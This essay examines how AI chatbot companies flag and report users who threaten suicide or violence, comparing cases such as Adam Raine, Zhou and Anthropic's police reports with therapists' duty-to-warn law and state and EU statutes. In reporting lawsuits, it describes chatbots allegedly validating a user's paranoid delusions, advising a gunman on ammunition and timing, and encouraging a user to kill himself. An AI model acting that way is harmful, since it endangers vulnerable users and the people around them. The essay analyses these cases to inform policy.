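Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson, calls the case the first major wrongful death suit against the company. The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed.

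The hard part of the case is working out what the flags meant. A flag might have sent his messages to a reviewer, changed how ChatGPT answered him, or only been recorded in a log that nobody opened. The last is quite possible, because OpenAI's investigators were not at first looking for users in distress. If that happened, the company had software that could detect the danger but no procedure for acting on it beyond the chat. Its threshold for self-harm was then not too high.

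OpenAI appears to have handled the two dangers very differently. About a dozen people at the company saw Van Rootselaar's messages and argued about them. Nobody has shown that any employee read Adam's while he was alive, although his family says the software flagged them repeatedly. The events of 2025 don't fit well with the usual view that companies act quickly on suicide and slowly on violence. For suicide, only the automated reply was quick, and OpenAI has admitted that it weakens in long conversations like Adam's.

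In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, after prosecutors had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of Phoenix Ikner, whom they identify as the gunman. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

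That is a prosecutor's opinion at the start of an investigation. The allegations are that ChatGPT may have advised the gunman which ammunition to use and where and when to strike, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026). Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued.

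*Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) counts more than 270 conversations between Ikner and ChatGPT in the year before the shooting. That is fewer than one a day, which is unremarkable for a student who uses a chatbot for coursework. The important questions are how many of the conversations were about guns or the campus, and how those read before anyone knew a shooting would follow.

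Hunters also ask about ammunition, and someone who wants a quiet table might ask when a student building is busiest. If Ikner's conversations consisted of requests like these, with no stated wish to hurt anybody, even a low threshold for reporting users might not have led OpenAI to report him. A better answer in the chat might have done more. Nobody has established whether OpenAI's software flagged him, so it is too early to call this a failure of escalation.

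### Danger to oneself and to others in the same person

The man mentioned earlier who killed his mother and then himself was Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut. His 83-year-old mother's estate sued OpenAI in late 2025, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated and amplified his paranoid delusions over months of conversation, according to Edelson, the law firm that brought the case.

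The deaths are established, but ChatGPT's part in them is alleged. The estate's lawyers argue that OpenAI is at fault more for what ChatGPT told a deluded man than for ignoring any threat that staff read. Someone who believes that people are plotting against him may never write that he wants to die or kill, so software that searches for suicidal statements or threats could miss him. Even a careful reader who noticed that he was ill would have had to choose between the procedure for self-harm and the one for threats to others, when neither or both might have applied.

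Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google on 4 March 2026 over his son's suicide. He says Jonathan had developed a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini, and alleges that it encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could "be together". According to Lior's summary of the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks. The father says the company never restricted or suspended the account, even after Jonathan uploaded photographs of knives and a video in which he wept and said he loved Gemini.

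Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks these were ample signs of possible danger to Gavalas and others, and that Google could have restricted his access or alerted the authorities. Thirty-eight flags in five weeks is slightly more than one a day. If the allegation is true, it is hard to see why no person looked at the account.

The 38 flags on Gavalas's account are hard to interpret without knowing what "sensitive content" covers and how many other users had as many flags. The phrase is broad and might include sexual or romantic messages as well as knives and suicide. If only fifty people in the country had a record like his, Google could have had someone read all their accounts in a morning, but if half a million did, the flags would have done little to distinguish him from other users. Google has the figures, and the father's lawyers may get them through the lawsuit.

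A company may also be unable to tell from photographs of knives whether a user is a danger to himself or to others. The same picture could come from someone who meant to hurt himself, someone who meant to hurt another person, or someone who collects knives. A company with separate procedures for suicide and violence has to guess which one applies before it has read enough to know. It can read the account without choosing either procedure.

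### When the company did call the police

The best-documented report concerns Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida whose girlfriend had left him after six months. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about the breakup, and within weeks he was describing how he would rape and murder her. He wrote that he would kill her "by the end of this month". According to the court documents that Lopez cites, he planned to wait for her in the car park of her gym with flowers and, if she rejected him, to shoot her and then himself.

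OpenAI reviewed the conversations and alerted the FBI. The FBI told police in Palm Beach County about them in May, according to an affidavit described in Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. The local sheriff's office received two months of Zhou's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, and police went to check that the woman was safe. These details come from 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today.

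The case is persuasive because the police found evidence beyond Zhou's conversations with ChatGPT. He had been harassing the woman from a series of app-generated phone numbers, and she had kept screenshots. He had sent her pictures of a rifle, a pistol, a shotgun, zip ties and latex gloves. She was afraid of him but had not gone to the police, partly because she hoped he would stop and partly because she still had feelings for him. Detectives could match what he had told ChatGPT with what he had sent her, and they concluded that he posed "a credible threat". Without OpenAI's report, they might not have learned about Zhou or the woman in time to protect her.

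Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written death threats and unlawful use of a communication device. He could have faced 25 years in prison. Under a plea deal that the woman approved, he received eight years' probation with no formal felony conviction, and he must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years. His lawyer blamed a severe mental health episode. 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the lawyer also said Zhou had not in fact owned any guns.

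Nobody can say whether Zhou would have killed her, but he had stalked her, and the police could act on that without predicting a murder. His planned suicide evidently didn't keep OpenAI from reporting him, so when a user threatens both suicide and violence against someone else, the threat to the other person seems to determine whether the company reports them.

The timing is less reassuring. Zhou started in March, but the local police didn't get his messages until May. If he wrote about the end of the month in March or April, his deadline had passed before anyone who could go to his home knew about it.

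Anthropic's report to the police in San Francisco also came late. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. The company called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* takes these times from a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Common Dreams dates the call to 2025, but August 2026 fits better with the rest of that paper's account.

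A company spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards process had worked "as intended". The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

A delay of almost four days is odd whether Anthropic took the threat seriously or doubted it. If the company took it seriously, it left a man with a rifle a whole weekend and a Monday in which to act. If its staff had doubts, they told the police something stronger than they believed, because the company reportedly said that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". There may be an innocent explanation, such as a flag that nobody read until Monday, but that would be a reason to have staff working on weekends.

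Common Dreams reports that Anthropic also gave the police no transcripts, and objects that officers therefore couldn't judge for themselves how serious the man had been. Sharing as little of a private conversation as possible has some merit, but whether a remark is a joke depends almost entirely on its context, so police who have only the company's summary can't easily correct the company's mistakes. Zhou's logs, which omit every reply, are only a partial improvement.

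Six weeks later Anthropic reported a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September she told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. At 1:07 a.m. the next day she wrote that this was the last chance, that she was done, and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the messages from coverage of the arrest report. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's software detected the messages and that a human review team then read them and alerted law enforcement.

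Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The offence carries up to 15 years in prison. She told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, concluded that users are "never truly anonymous" (Constantin, 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'*). The court set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November.

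The messages alone explain why a reviewer would call. She had named a target and said that she was armed, and after a day she had not calmed down. But someone could also write exactly this in a real diary and then go to work. The arrest shows that the police and a prosecutor took her words seriously, but not that she would have acted on them, because in Florida the written threat can itself be the crime.

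"I'm done" might also mean that a person is thinking of dying. If Anthropic's reviewers considered that reading, it called for a gentler response than deputies at her door, though they could hardly have ignored the gun.

Both of Anthropic's cases involved an unusual alleged target, the company itself in one and a police agency in the other. Any employer would report a threat to kill its staff, and a sheriff's office is likely to act quickly on a threat to shoot its own deputies. Neither case is much evidence of what Anthropic would do if a user threatened an ex-girlfriend or a colleague, as Ben did.

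### The cases that never reach the news

The table compares the eight cases. "Alleged" marks a claim that comes from a complaint or a prosecutor and that no court has yet accepted.

| Case | What the user wrote | Did software flag it? | Did staff read it? | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) | Scenes of gun violence over several days | Yes | Yes | Banned the account; told police only after the attack | She killed eight people and herself |
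| Adam Raine (OpenAI) | Months of messages before his suicide | Alleged, repeatedly | Not known | Alleged: no meaningful intervention | Suicide at 16 |
| Florida State (OpenAI) | Alleged: sought advice on ammunition, place and time | Not known | Not known | No earlier report known | Two people killed |
| Soelberg (OpenAI) | Alleged: paranoid delusions | Not known | Not known | No earlier report known | He killed his mother and himself |
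| Gavalas (Google) | Alleged: love for the chatbot, with photographs of knives | Alleged, 38 times | Not known | Alleged: no restriction | Suicide |
| Zhou (OpenAI) | Plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend, then shoot himself | Yes | Yes | Reported him to the FBI | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| San Francisco (Anthropic) | That he had a rifle and was targeting the chief executive | Apparently | Apparently | Reported him after almost four days; banned him | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
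| Bonita Springs (Anthropic) | Threat to shoot up a sheriff's office | Yes, per the arrest report | Yes, per the arrest report | Reported her | Arrest and felony charge |

The cases in the table became public because somebody died, police arrested somebody, or a journalist got hold of a police report. The count of five misses and two or three successes is therefore not a reliable score of the companies' decisions. A table like this will never include users who wrote something frightening, were not reported, and then hurt no one. There may be a great many of them, and each is a point in favour of a high threshold.

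False reports are nearly as hard to see. Suppose two companies each refer 800 users a year to the police. At one company, 400 of those users would have attacked someone, and at the other only eight would have. If newspapers cover eight arrests from each company's referrals, the public record looks the same for both. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter of 2026, and only a few of its reports have ever become news stories. The San Francisco man's case is a rare public example of a report that led to no charge, and it probably made the news because the person he named is famous.

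Geography also skews the sample. Three of the eight cases are from Florida, which may reflect the state's unusually open arrest records and its law on written threats more than how Floridians talk to chatbots.

The record of self-harm cases is even less complete. Someone who sees a helpline number in a chat, calls it and survives has no reason to sue, and the company may never find out. Failures can also go unreported, because many families don't realize they can get access to a relative's chat logs, as Edelson points out. There may be other teenagers whose messages the software flagged and whose parents have never read them.

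## What must therapists do when a patient threatens suicide or violence?

Therapists had to decide when to disclose a patient's secrets long before chatbot companies existed, and American courts have argued about it for fifty years. In most states, a therapist must act if a patient seriously threatens to hurt someone else. If a patient is suicidal, the therapist must treat the patient with care, but in California this duty doesn't include telling the patient's family.

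### The Tarasoff case

A duty to protect is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to keep someone safe from a person who threatens them. For therapists, it goes back to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court was deciding only whether Tatiana Tarasoff's parents could sue, so it assumed that the facts they alleged were true.

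In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore spoke to two campus police officers and then wrote to their chief, asking for help confining Poddar.

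Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter and ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and not to have Poddar held. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October, shortly after her return, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

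By telling the police, Moore had done the most that OpenAI's published procedure provides for in Ben's case. The court decided that this might not have been enough. It held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents "a serious danger of violence to another", he must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to warn her, calling the police or doing something else. Moore and his colleagues knew that Poddar was free again, so Tarasoff's parents could argue that reasonable care required a warning.

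OpenAI doesn't say it would warn the colleague whom Ben threatens. If officers talked to Ben, found him reasonable and left, the colleague would be in Tarasoff's position. A company may be unable to find the person threatened, and police can pass on a warning. They went to check on the woman Darren Zhou had threatened, but they didn't warn Tarasoff.

People ordinarily have no legal duty to control what someone else does or to warn those he might hurt. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. It found no such relationship between the campus police and either Poddar or Tarasoff, so the officers had no duty to warn her. State law also gave the officers and the therapists immunity for failing to keep Poddar confined. This is partly why the case became famous for its ruling on warnings, even though it also involved a failed attempt to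 detain him.

The therapists mainly objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies told the court that such forecasts are wrong more often than right. The judges accepted that prediction was difficult but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives that might be saved. They also pointed out that a warning harms a patient far less than confinement does. Even so, they didn't want therapists to report threats routinely, because patients make many threats and carry out few.

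Two of the judges who wrote separately raised doubts that apply equally to companies. Justice Mosk would have imposed the duty only on a therapist who had actually predicted violence. He wrote that asking what other therapists would have predicted would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". His narrower rule would still be hard to apply when colleagues disagree, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did over Tumbler Ridge.

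Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He predicted that patients would avoid treatment, hide their worst thoughts or lose trust in the therapist, and that therapists afraid of lawsuits would commit too many harmless people to hospital. The majority had called the harm a warning does to a patient uncertain and conjectural. Clark's forecast was also conjecture in 1976, but researchers could later test it.

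### Different rules in different states

The 1976 decision replaced one from 1974. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, the first opinion referred to a duty to warn, and the second broadened it to a duty to protect, which a therapist might satisfy in ways other than warning.

California's legislature then narrowed the duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits* described a bill under which therapists would have to act only on "serious threats" of physical violence that the patient had "communicated". The state adopted a statute in 1985. According to Lior, a 2013 amendment dropped the word "warn" and left a duty to protect, which therapists satisfy by making reasonable efforts to notify both the police, as Moore did, and the threatened person, which nobody did for Tarasoff.

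Lior counts 29 states where therapists have a duty to warn or protect. Another 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four have neither rule.

The rules also differ within each group. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) shows that Arizona is among the stricter states about what triggers the duty. The patient must explicitly threaten an identifiable victim with imminent serious harm or death, and must appear to have the intent and ability to carry out the threat. By 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported, Nebraska and Washington had extended the duty to anyone a patient endangered, even if the patient had threatened nobody in particular. A Nebraska court held a psychiatrist responsible after a psychotic patient fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub.

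Ben would probably meet even Arizona's standard, since he has identified a colleague, stated his intent and mentioned a gun in his car. The messages that OpenAI reviewed before Tumbler Ridge are a harder case because, according to the public account, they described scenes of gun violence with no identified victim. A therapist in Arizona might have had no duty to act on them, while a therapist in Nebraska might have had one.

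After a mass shooting, New York went further and required mental health providers to report people "likely" to do harm. The resulting database came to include about 75,000 people, according to MDedge, which published psychiatrists' criticism of such laws. Andrew Cuomo, then the governor, said the measure had kept guns away from dangerous people. A list that long must include many people who would never have hurt anyone, though he may have been right about some of them.

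### When the patient is the one in danger

Tammy Bellah died of an overdose in April 1973. Her psychiatrist in Berkeley, Daniel Greenson, had concluded in his notes that she was disposed to suicide. Her parents, Melanie and Robert Bellah, were spending the academic year in Princeton, New Jersey. They sued him for failing to prevent her death and to warn them how serious her condition was. Melanie was one of the lawyers in the case, and is almost certainly the lawyer of the same name listed in the Tarasoff opinion among the outsiders who supported Tarasoff's parents.

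In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal said that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take suitable steps to prevent it. Medical experts would testify at trial about which steps were suitable. The court also said that the psychiatrist has no duty to tell the patient's parents what she has said in treatment. It read *Tarasoff* as requiring therapists to keep a confidence unless they had to break it "to avert danger to others", and thought that a duty to disclose signs of suicidal feeling could discourage patients from getting effective treatment.

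The Bellahs lost in the end because they had sued too late. Ten years later, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), judges on the Supreme Court of California therefore treated *Bellah*'s discussion of duty as dictum, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case. This makes *Bellah* weaker authority than its fame suggests, though it still describes how California law has developed.

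*Kockelman v. Segal* (1998) strengthened the duty of care in California. William Kockelman had killed himself three days after an appointment with his psychiatrist, and a trial judge had dismissed his widow's suit on the ground that psychiatrists owe no such duty to outpatients. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a psychiatrist must use reasonable professional care with every patient. That care may include steps to prevent suicide, but the psychiatrist doesn't guarantee that the patient will survive.

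Hospitals can do more to protect a patient, so courts can expect more of them. The Kockelman opinion recounts an older case in which a hospital's staff found a suicidal woman stacking furniture under an open third-floor window. Her doctor ordered round-the-clock surveillance, but the next day she stacked the furniture under the same window again and jumped to her death. California's highest court held that a jury could infer that the hospital had probably been negligent. In Nally, the same court refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on a church's pastoral counsellors, who were not licensed therapists and had no control over the young man's surroundings.

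Not every state follows California's approach. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) reports that about half of the states keep an old rule under which nobody is liable for malpractice that leads to a suicide. The law in those states treats the suicide itself, not the doctor's mistake, as the cause of death. A psychiatrist there may still have a professional ethical duty to provide good care, but the family can't sue over the death.

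Axios therefore oversimplified when it wrote that a therapist would have to report a patient who was a danger to herself. In California, a therapist treating Ana would have to assess the danger and respond competently. The response might include more frequent appointments, a change of medication, a hospital stay or a call to her sister, though under the Bellah decision her sister has no right to a call.

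The table sets a California therapist's obligations beside OpenAI's published practice for adult users.

| Who might hear of it | California therapist | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The person whom a patient or user threatens | Therapist must make reasonable efforts to notify them | No warning described |
| Police, about a threat to someone else | Therapist must make reasonable efforts to notify them | Notified if the risk is imminent and credible |
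| Family or friends, about a risk of suicide | No duty to tell them | Trusted contact, if the user named one |
| Emergency services, about a risk of suicide | May be part of careful treatment | No referrals, under the policy stated in 2025 |

Therapists therefore have a stronger duty to tell outsiders when a patient threatens someone else. OpenAI, by contrast, is readier to contact family and friends about suicide than about violence. The difference is greatest for teenagers. Greenson had no duty to tell Tammy Bellah's parents about the danger, whereas OpenAI might alert a teenager's parents if their accounts were linked.

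Bellah does not show that OpenAI has its priorities backwards, because the court was deciding whether to force psychiatrists to break a confidence, and an adult who names a trusted contact has agreed to the disclosure beforehand. A therapist can make the same arrangement with a patient. OpenAI also provides no treatment that a disclosure could disrupt. That weakens one of the court's reasons for protecting confidentiality, though some users would still say less if they expected OpenAI to message their parents.

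### Rules that treat both dangers alike

Rules on what therapists may disclose usually cover threats of both suicide and violence. The federal privacy rule under HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, allows a health provider to disclose information to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to anyone's health or safety, including the patient's. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to help, which could include a relative, the police or the intended victim. The rule permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and it doesn't override stricter state laws.

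State laws often follow the same pattern. A Connecticut statute quoted by Edwards lets a psychologist break confidentiality over a risk of imminent injury "to the person or to other individuals". California's evidence code, which the Tarasoff court relied on, has a similar exception for a patient who is dangerous "to himself or to the person or property of another". The broad permissions in Anthropic's and Google's privacy policies look much like these laws.

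The power to hospitalize people against their will also covers both suicide and violence. In California, police officers and certain professionals can have someone held for up to 72 hours for assessment if a mental disorder makes that person a danger to themselves or to others. A clinician whose patient has both suicidal and violent thoughts doesn't have to decide which is the real problem before seeking hospital admission.

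Horty Springer's *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med. Ctr* describes a patient who told his parents that he was suicidal and wanted to kill his former girlfriend's boyfriend. They rushed him to a hospital, where a social worker concluded that he met the criteria for involuntary hospitalization. Two days later he killed the boyfriend and then himself. The boyfriend's family sued because nobody at the hospital had warned their son. The power to hospitalize patients who are a danger to themselves or others doesn't remove the need to warn a potential victim, because the patient may soon leave the hospital.

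A user may write at length about suicide and hint once at killing someone. A clinician would ask about both in the same interview, but OpenAI describes a separate procedure for each.

### Canada's three tests

Canada's leading case began in Vancouver, when a man charged with sexually assaulting a prostitute saw a psychiatrist at his lawyer's request. The lawyer told the man that the conversation was privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. The man described detailed plans to murder prostitutes in the city's Downtown Eastside. The psychiatrist told the lawyer that the man was dangerous and would probably offend again without treatment. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not be told this opinion, he asked the courts to let him disclose it.

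In *Jones v. Smith* (1999), better known as *Smith v. Jones*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled six to three that the psychiatrist could disclose what he knew. The court set out three factors for deciding when public safety outweighs the privilege: clarity (whether the danger is to an identifiable person or group), seriousness (whether there is a risk of death or serious bodily harm, which can include serious psychological harm), and imminence (how soon the danger threatens). Judges may weigh these factors differently in different cases, and any disclosure should include only what is necessary to protect the public.

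The three dissenters also wanted the authorities to be warned, but they would have let the psychiatrist disclose his opinion that the man was dangerous and not the man's confession. Similarly, Anthropic reportedly gave the San Francisco police its conclusion without a transcript.

The case allowed disclosure but did not require it. The first judge had ordered the psychiatrist to tell the police and prosecutors, but the appeal court changed the order to let him decide whether to tell them, and the Supreme Court upheld that change. Renke's *Secrets and Lives*, a comment on the decision, says the exception applies when a client is a danger to an innocent third party and was not designed for a client who endangers only himself.

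OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" sounds much like the Canadian factors, but the criteria it has used since at least February 2026 are looser in one respect. The company will consider a report even if the user has named no target, while Canada's clarity factor calls for an identifiable person or group. Canadian judges accepted the prostitutes of one district as specific enough, but they might not accept "people in my town." The judges had good reason to be stricter. They were setting aside lawyer-client privilege, which the law protects more strongly than almost any other confidence, while no such privilege covers a conversation with ChatGPT.

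### Did the duty to warn reduce killings?

Justice Clark predicted that a duty to warn would lead to more violence. Over the following decades, states adopted such duties at different times, and some never did, which allowed Edwards (2014) to test the prediction in *Doing Their Duty*. He found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5%. In a state of ten million people, that would be roughly 40 more homicides a year.

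Edwards explains his method in an earlier version of the paper, in his 2011 dissertation. He compared each state with itself before and after its law changed, using data from 1981 to 2003 and allowing for national trends and each state's own trend. He also adjusted for unemployment, policing, cocaine, the supply of psychologists and many other factors. Laws that only permitted a warning had no clear effect. When he excluded killings by strangers, the estimated increase under mandatory laws rose to around 10% or 12%. That fits the theory, because patients who name a victim to a therapist usually know that person.

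His explanation was close to Clark's. Patients who expect a therapist to report them may say less or stay away, and therapists who fear lawsuits may avoid risky patients. He cited a survey in which a quarter of therapists thought patients had become more reluctant to talk about violence or other sensitive subjects, and a later one in which 60% thought so. But he acknowledged that therapists had an interest in exaggerating the damage, and he didn't test which of these explanations was right.

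The 5% figure is uncertain. In the dissertation's main estimate, the margin of error runs from roughly no effect to a 12% increase. The estimate for permissive laws is even less precise, running from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 11%, so the data can't show that a permissive law is safer than a mandatory one. Edwards nevertheless recommended that states switch from mandatory to permissive laws.

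In the four states where courts had only signalled that they would probably adopt the duty, however, the same method implies about 16% fewer killings by people who weren't strangers to the victim. It is hard to believe that a hint from a court prevented so many killings when an actual duty led to more killings elsewhere, so something other than the laws may explain both results.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Edwards cites British research attributing about 10% of homicides to people recently in contact with mental health services. If the American share were similar, killings by that group would have to rise by about half to raise total homicides by 5%. He argues that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. That makes the effect more plausible, but the laws would still have to have had a very strong effect on a fairly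 small number of people.

He tried to rule out other causes by checking whether the laws also seemed to raise manslaughter, which they shouldn't affect. But one of the dissertation's two manslaughter tables repeats almost all of the homicide estimates to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. The other has margins of error too wide to exclude a 5% rise in manslaughter. The dissertation's check therefore does little to rule out other causes, though the journal version, published three years later, may have corrected the table.

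Duty-to-warn laws may also affect suicide. *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (Edwards, 2013) found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws, but no effect among adults. If that is right, a rule meant to protect Ben's colleague could harm a teenager who has threatened nobody, by making her less willing to confide in a therapist. But adults have at least as much reason to fear that a therapist will report them, so the lack of an effect among them is a reason to be cautious about this finding.

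Later work by Dillbary and colleagues points in a similar direction. They found signs that making psychiatrists more widely liable for suicides may backfire, and suggested that the old rule against such liability might be the best policy for mental health specialists. Edwards worked on all of these studies, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Overall, the research provides little evidence that mandatory warnings reduce killings statewide, and it doesn't establish that they increase them. It also can't show whether a particular warning, such as a phone call to Tatiana Tarasoff in October 1969, would have saved someone. AI companies should still take Clark's mechanism seriously, because a user who fears a report can stop typing more easily than a patient can leave treatment.

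### What a therapist has that a company lacks

The law requires a lot of therapists partly because they are in a good position to judge the risk. Kockelman's psychiatrist saw him regularly for 17 months. The psychiatrist knew that Kockelman's depression usually worsened in winter, adjusted his drugs as it changed, and was surprised when acute depression returned in July 1993. He also had notes from other doctors at the clinic and talked to Kockelman's wife, who had once seen cuts on her husband's wrists.

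Kockelman still died, although his wife thought he was "like a new person" in the week before his death. Police officers spoke with Poddar face to face and found him rational. Close contact improves the evidence but doesn't make it reliable, and a reviewer at an AI company has much less contact with the user. Even a user's full chat history may omit a diagnosis, a previous suicide attempt or a gun that the police have already seized.

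Therapists also differ from AI developers and moderators in their training. The Tarasoff court judged a therapist by the skill and knowledge of the profession. Lior asks how developers or moderators could have the expertise to anticipate violence when even trained psychotherapists struggle to do so. OpenAI partly addresses this by having experts help with difficult cases, but this depends on the first reviewer recognizing that a case is difficult.

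Therapists and AI companies also differ in scale. Lior points out that a therapist can treat only a limited number of patients, while AI companies hold private information from millions of users. A therapist with forty patients can think about each of them every week, but ChatGPT has so many users that software has to select whose messages a person will see. A rule that leads to one unnecessary warning in a therapist's career could lead to an enormous number at an AI company.

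A therapist can also find out more before acting. She can ask a patient whether he owns a gun, call him the next morning, or move his next appointment up. OpenAI doesn't describe any step where a reviewer talks to the user. A therapist could at least have asked Zhou whether he owned guns, and his lawyer later said he had owned none.

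## What does the law require of AI companies?

American AI companies must report child sexual abuse material when they discover it on their services. No federal statute requires them to report a user who threatens suicide or threatens to kill someone else. Since late 2025, a growing number of states have required some chatbot companies to respond to talk of suicide by referring the user to a crisis line, and bereaved families are asking the courts to require more than that.

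### What companies must report and what they may report

Federal law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports on to police. A company that knowingly fails to report faces large fines. The law does not require companies to search for the material.

This duty is fairly easy to apply because the material itself is illegal. A reviewer can report such an image without predicting what its owner will do next. Deciding whether to report Ben, who says he is going to shoot a colleague, depends mostly on predicting whether he will do it.

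Federal law allows companies to disclose users' messages in an emergency but does not require them to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids email and data-storage companies to hand over their customers' messages. One exception allows emergency disclosure, the voluntary release of data to the authorities, when a company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to "any person", including the user, requires it to act without delay. If the act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could lawfully send police the messages of Ana, who is saving pills, as well as Ben's. OpenAI itself chose the policy of referring only threats to others.

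It isn't settled whether the act, which was written for email, covers chatbots. If it doesn't, its ban on disclosure doesn't apply either. In both cases, the act doesn't require OpenAI to contact anyone.

European Union law comes closer to requiring companies to report users. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the main EU law on online platforms, applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A host must promptly tell the authorities if it learns something that makes it suspect that a crime threatening a person's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The crime need not be imminent, so Article 18 could cover conversations like those before Tumbler Ridge, in which OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan.

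Article 18 would not cover Ana's case wherever suicide is not a crime. It might cover someone urging her to kill herself, because many European countries punish that. For a company that counts as a host, European law therefore requires one half of OpenAI's distinction. The company must report a suspected murder plan, but Article 18 does not require it to report a suicide plan.

Whether chatbot companies count as hosts is debatable. ChatGPT stores conversations so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting. But the chatbot also writes half of each conversation, and EU lawmakers designed the rules mainly for services that store what other people post. A regulator could reply that Ben's own messages are the kind of stored information the article covers. A company with European users would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

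### Suicide protocols in the American states

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversation (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The statute's central section, published by the New York State Senate as *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a service such as 988. The section doesn't cover threats against other people. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

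An earlier bill for the same part of the state's code did cover them. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025) would have required a protocol for suicide and self-harm, physical harm to others, and financial harm to others. It would also have let people sue if somebody else hurt them because a company had broken the rules. For every danger, the bill prescribed a referral to a suicide hotline or another crisis service. That suits Ana and may help Ben, but it is a poor response to a user who plans to defraud his aunt. This may be part of why the final law leaves out harm to others, though that is a guess.

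California's governor signed a similar law in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The law has no rule for users who threaten someone else.

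ChatGPT may well meet California's definition of a companion chatbot, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as one. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

People injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A person whom Ben shot would struggle to sue on this basis, since OpenAI would not have broken any rule about violence. A victim might have a stronger case if the attacker had also talked about suicide and the chatbot had failed to refer him to a crisis line. The victim could then argue that the referral would have prevented the attack too, but that would be very hard to prove.

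From July 2027, companies must also tell California each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. These figures will be useful, although a high number could mean either that many users are in distress or that the software is overly sensitive. SB 243 does not require companies to disclose how often they ban users for violence or report them to police.

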